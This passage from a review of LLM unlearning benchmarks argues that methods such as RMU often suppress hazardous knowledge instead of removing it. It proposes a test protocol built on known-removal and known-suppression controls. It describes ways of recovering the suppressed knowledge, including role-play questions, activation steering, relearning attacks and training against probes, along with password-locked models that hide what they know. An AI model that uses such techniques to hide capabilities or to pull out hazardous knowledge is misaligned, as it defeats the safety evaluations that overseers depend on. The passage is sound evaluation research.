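| NPO | 0 | 24.4% | 0 |
| Gradient ascent with training on the retain set | 31.0 | 108.1% | 27.3 |

Gradient ascent gets a perfect score for forgetting, and its leakage is close to the reference's, but the model can no longer answer questions about any of the news. Adding training on the retain set brings its knowledge of the forgotten news within about 2 points of the reference, but its leakage is then one of the worst in the study. A model can therefore match the reference on one measure and still be very different from it.

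*RWKU* (Jin, Cao et al., 2024) provides some of what TOFU and MUSE lack. It tests unlearning on people that language models already know from pretraining, and it provides no forget set because nobody could list every document that mentions a person such as Stephen King. More than half of its 13,131 test questions are adversarial, including some that ask the model to play a role. Treated models revealed more on these and on fill-in-the-blank questions than on ordinary ones.

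A model should also keep what it knows about people and things linked to the target, and RWKU has 11,379 questions to check this. But facts about King's novels are also facts about King, so without a reference we can't tell how much of this neighbouring knowledge a model should lose.

### What small changes to the questions revealed

*Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, by Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), argues against relying on separate questions about what to forget and what to keep. They surveyed 72 papers from 2024 and found that 82% used this design. They then repeated some of the tests with harmless changes to the questions.

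A treated model should still answer ordinary MMLU questions well. One test for WMDP replaced one wrong option in these questions with "SARS-CoV-2". On college biology, the original Zephyr-7B lost 2 points and the RMU version lost 20. Across all of MMLU, they lost 12 and 27 points respectively.

These losses show that the name of a virus disrupts the model's answers on other subjects, as one would expect if RMU works like a switch. They don't show that RMU left hazardous knowledge in the model, because none of the questions were about hazards. A model that had never been trained on material about dangerous viruses should lose about as much as the original did, so a benchmark that included such a model as a known-removal control could have used the losses to distinguish it from the RMU model.

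Thaker, Hu and colleagues also joined pairs of TOFU questions, one about an author to forget and one about an author to keep. In their example, the retrained model invented an answer to the first and got the second right. A model trained to say it didn't know refused both. ECO, a filter that leaves the language model unchanged, let both questions through, and the model answered both correctly.

Another problem is that ECO's near-perfect scores on WMDP came partly from the question format. The testing software puts a line above each question that names its topic, such as "college biology", and WMDP's topics never include the word "college". The classifier in the first version of ECO had learned to rely on this word. Without the line, it sorted hazardous from harmless questions with 37% accuracy, worse than guessing. Thaker, Hu and colleagues got fairly good results from a classifier they trained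 on other WMDP questions, so filters can work here.

### Testing the tests

Before trusting a metric, it makes sense to test it on models known to have been trained with or without certain facts. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 metrics in *OpenUnlearning*. They trained 30 small models on TOFU facts and 30 on similar text without those facts, then measured how reliably each metric gave the first group higher scores. On their scale, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance.

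They also examined about 400 treated models and kept those that a metric had judged to be successfully unlearned and that were still useful. They trained these models on the forget set again, did the same with a reference that had never seen it, and calculated

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference's score}}{\text{rise in the treated model's score}},\;1\right).$$

If the reference rises by 0.2 and the treated model by 0.5, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that the metric passed a model that still had some of the knowledge. Another test rounded each weight to four bits, which adds no knowledge, and penalised metrics whose scores rose afterwards.

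| Metric | Separates models with and without the facts | Relearning | Rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength (how little of an answer the model needs before it can complete the rest) | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Word overlap with the right answer | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.93 |
| Probability of a reworded right answer | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The truth ratio, which TOFU relies on, was the best at separating models with the facts from models without them. But many of the models that passed on this metric relearned the facts much faster than the reference model did. In a presentation of the work, the researchers conclude that no metric is truly faithful or robust.

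The 30 models that knew the facts weren't hiding them, so the truth ratio's score of 0.95 shows that it detects knowledge a model doesn't hide. To find out whether a metric also detects hidden knowledge, researchers would have to add control models known to be suppressing knowledge, such as password-locked models. Dorna and colleagues say that tougher test models will be necessary as metrics improve.

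Their ranking of unlearning methods has a different flaw. It combines forgetting, privacy and usefulness by harmonic mean, and gives a higher mark for more forgetting, however far a method goes past the reference. The reference itself gets 0.31 for forgetting, 1.00 for privacy and 0.99 for usefulness, or 0.58 overall. An imaginary method with 0.60, 0.90 and 0.95 would get

$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{0.60}+\frac{1}{0.90}+\frac{1}{0.95}}\approx 0.78.$$

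It would beat the model it is supposed to match. Scoring the distance from the reference would avoid this.

### A protocol for crediting removal

Yoon and colleagues recommend that anyone who claims unlearning name a reference model, say how it was made, and report how far the treated model is from it on several measures. They also recommend judging the treated model's usefulness against the reference, testing for skills the forget set may have taught, and trying to recover the forgotten material. If no reference is available, they suggest justifying a substitute or making a different claim, for instance that the model no longer discloses certain information.

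The protocol below combines these recommendations with the idea of testing the tests and with Deeb and Roger's relearning test. None of the four benchmarks follows it in full. It requires a treated model, a known-removal control and at least one known-suppression control, all of similar size and design.

| Measurement | Would refute removal | Would be consistent with removal | Control it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
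| Default score | Well above the known-removal control, or so far below guessing that the model must know what to avoid | About the same as the control | Known-removal control, scored by the same rule |
| Reworded questions | Accuracy rises more than the control's | Both models change by about the same amount | Known-removal control, and a gated model that recognises only the standard wording |
| Probe | Reads answers better from the treated model than from the control | Does equally well on both | The same probe trained on the known-removal control, and a suppressed model in which it does find the answers |
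| Elicitation adapted to the method | Brings out more right answers than the same search does on the control | Equally little success on both | Known-removal control, to catch searches that give answers away, and a model that hides knowledge in a similar way |
| Relearning on independent facts | The treated model recovers held-out facts earlier than the control, or recovers more of them | The two learning curves stay together | Known-removal control with the same data and the same choice of settings, and a suppressed model |
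| General ability | Cannot refute removal by itself, but damage makes low scores elsewhere hard to interpret | The same as the control on general questions and on harmless questions close to the target | Known-removal control, with the original model to show what has changed |

A benchmark's test of general ability needs to include harmless questions close to the target, because a broad test hides local damage. Ataee and Triantafillou found that an RMU version of Llama-3.1-8B had the same perplexity as the original model on Wikipedia text, but about 100 times the original's on harmless text from the same fields as the hazards and about 10,000 times on the hazardous text. If the original perplexity on the hazardous text was about 10, the new one was about 100,000, which is close to guessing at random from the model's whole vocabulary. A model trained on ordinary English but not on the hazardous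 papers would predict them far better.

A benchmark should credit removal only up to a stated amount of effort, and only when two conditions hold. The treated model must match the known-removal control on every test, and the same set of tests must expose every known-suppression control. Write $s_j(M)$ for model $M$'s score on test $j$, with $U$ for the treated model, $C$ for the known-removal control and $H$ for a known-suppression control. If $\tau_j$ is the largest difference that doesn't matter, the rule is

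$$|s_j(U)-s_j(C)|\le\tau_j\quad\text{for every test } j,$$

$$s_j(H)-s_j(C)>\tau_j\quad\text{for at least one test } j \text{ of hidden knowledge, for each } H.$$

Suppose that after relearning, the treated model scores 31%, the known-removal control 30% and the suppressed model 58%. The treated model passes this test because its score is within the 5-point tolerance of the control's. If the suppressed model had scored only 32%, the treated model's 31% would be very weak evidence of removal, because the test would have failed to detect knowledge that the suppressed model certainly still had.

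The rule requires a match within a tolerance, and a high p-value is not enough to show one. The whole confidence interval for the difference between the two models' accuracies has to fit inside $\pm\tau_j$. With 1,273 questions and accuracy around 30%, a 95% interval extends about 3.6 points either side, so a tolerance of 5 points allows an observed difference of up to 1.4 points. With only 157 questions, the number of held-out facts in Deeb and Roger's main experiments, the interval extends 10 points either side, so no result could meet the same tolerance. Meeting it would take about 650 questions even if the two models scored the same.

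Models trained without the material also differ from one another, as Yong and colleagues found with their ten image classifiers. Using several such models as controls would show how large a tolerance is reasonable.

The result has to include how much effort testers spent trying to bring the behaviour back. For example, a benchmark might credit removal "up to 20,000 automated prompts and 1,000 steps of further training on biology text, with 40 settings tried". Qi and colleagues compared this kind of narrow claim to the rating on a safe. Anyone who later runs a longer test then knows which part of the claim they are extending.

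Toxic writing has no independent facts to hold out, so the nearest equivalent is to compare how fast the treated model relearns abusive writing with how fast a model trained on filtered text learns it. The standard then depends partly on the choice of filter.

### What the protocol says about RMU

RMU can't pass the protocol, but the reasons show which tests matter. The figures below come from different models and papers, not from a single run.

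| Measurement | Published result | Model | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default score, biology | 29.9%, down from 64.4% | Zephyr-7B | Łucki and colleagues |
| Rewording and other simple prompts | At most 29.3% | Zephyr-7B | Doshi and Stickland |
| Reading answers from the activations | 31.8% at the best layer | Zephyr-7B | Łucki and colleagues |
| Adapted elicitation | 53.9% with added text, 64.7% with changed activations | Zephyr-7B | Łucki and colleagues |
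| Relearning on independent facts | At least 88% of the original's accuracy | Llama 3 8B | Deeb and Roger |
| General ability | MMLU 57.1%, down from 58.1% | Zephyr-7B | Łucki and colleagues |
| Harmless questions close to the target | 47%, down from 98% | Zephyr-7B | Diamant and colleagues |

A benchmark that stopped after the first three rows might have credited RMU with removal. The elicitation and relearning results both refute that conclusion, and the recovery with changed activations is so large that we can interpret it without a known-removal control. The tests also detected suppression in Łucki and colleagues' refusal-trained copy, which is close to a known-suppression control.

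TOFU does have a reference model to compare against. Dorna and colleagues ranked RMU second of eight methods on TOFU, even though its scores differed from the reference model's on all three measures: 0.47 against 0.31 for forgetting, 0.50 against 1.00 for privacy, and 0.61 against 0.99 for usefulness.

### Cost

Running every test on three or more models takes a lot of compute. The organisers of a 2023 unlearning competition suggested comparing more than 500 copies of a model, but Maini and colleagues ruled this out for language models because it would take too much. They settled for one reference model and a test on its outputs.

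Much of this testing is avoidable because a single clear failure is enough to deny credit. A benchmark could start with relearning, which most methods have failed within a few hundred steps, and run the long prompt searches only on methods that pass. It could also run the full protocol on small models. An experiment on Dorna and colleagues' smallest TOFU model, which has 1 billion weights, takes about 15 minutes on one graphics processor with 20 gigabytes of memory.

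Stopping the tests early means that methods that fail aren't compared in detail, and some of those might be good enough for a closed service. Testing on small models has a bigger drawback, because a method that removes a fact from a model with 1 billion weights may only suppress it in one a hundred times larger. A developer would still need to run the strongest tests on the model it plans to release.

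### No retrained reference

Nobody will retrain a leading model from scratch for each unlearning experiment. Yoon and colleagues argue that removal should not be redefined just because it is hard to measure, and they suggest the first three substitutes for retraining below. The other two come from work on hazardous knowledge and independent facts.

| Substitute | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Repeat only the fine-tuning, without the forget set | Covers only material learned in fine-tuning, which may be easier to remove |
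| Retrain a smaller model without the material | The result may not hold for the larger model |
| Use a version saved before the material entered training | It has had less training of every kind, so it may relearn slowly for unrelated reasons |
| Apply the method to an unfiltered model and compare it with a filtered twin | Tests the method and not the developer's own model |
| Use facts that nobody can guess, with chance accuracy as the comparison | Covers isolated facts but not skills, and has no control for the speed of relearning |

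For hazardous biology, the filtered twin is the best substitute available. *Deep Ignorance* provides pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, so a researcher could apply RMU to the unfiltered model, then run all the tests on the result and on the filtered model. Because the filtered model also lacks some harmless biology, the treated model could relearn faster simply because it kept that knowledge, and the protocol would wrongly deny it credit. The protocol could also wrongly grant credit if the unlearning method damaged the treated model's biology just enough to slow its relearning to the filtered model's pace. The harmless questions close to the target would help detect both errors.

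### Methods tuned to the tests

Once a benchmark publishes its tests, developers can train against them. Rupa and Andy defeated a probe by training against it, while other probes still worked. In TamperBench, a defence tuned against a weak attack failed against a strong one. Even without intending to cheat, researchers tend to keep the version of a method that scores best.

An outside group could keep its own questions and attacks private, as the UK AI Security Institute did in Che and colleagues' study. But other researchers can't check private tests for mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues found twelve defects in a single set of refusal measurements. The private tests also need to differ in kind from the public ones, which WMDP's private questions do not.

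A benchmark that tests relearning on independent facts can make its procedure public if it splits the facts at random after the developer submits a model, because nobody can then tune a method to the particular facts used for training. A developer can still make a model resist brief further training in general, as RepNoise and TAR were meant to do, so the testers should also vary the learning rate and the length of the run without announcing the values.

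Thaker, Hu and colleagues doubt that better benchmarks will be enough. They expect each fix to lead to methods that get around it, and would prefer algorithms with a mathematical guarantee. They accept that existing guarantees mostly apply to simpler models or to knowledge added by fine-tuning. Until guarantees cover knowledge from pretraining, a benchmark that credits removal should report the date and the tests used, and should withdraw the credit if a new test recovers the material.
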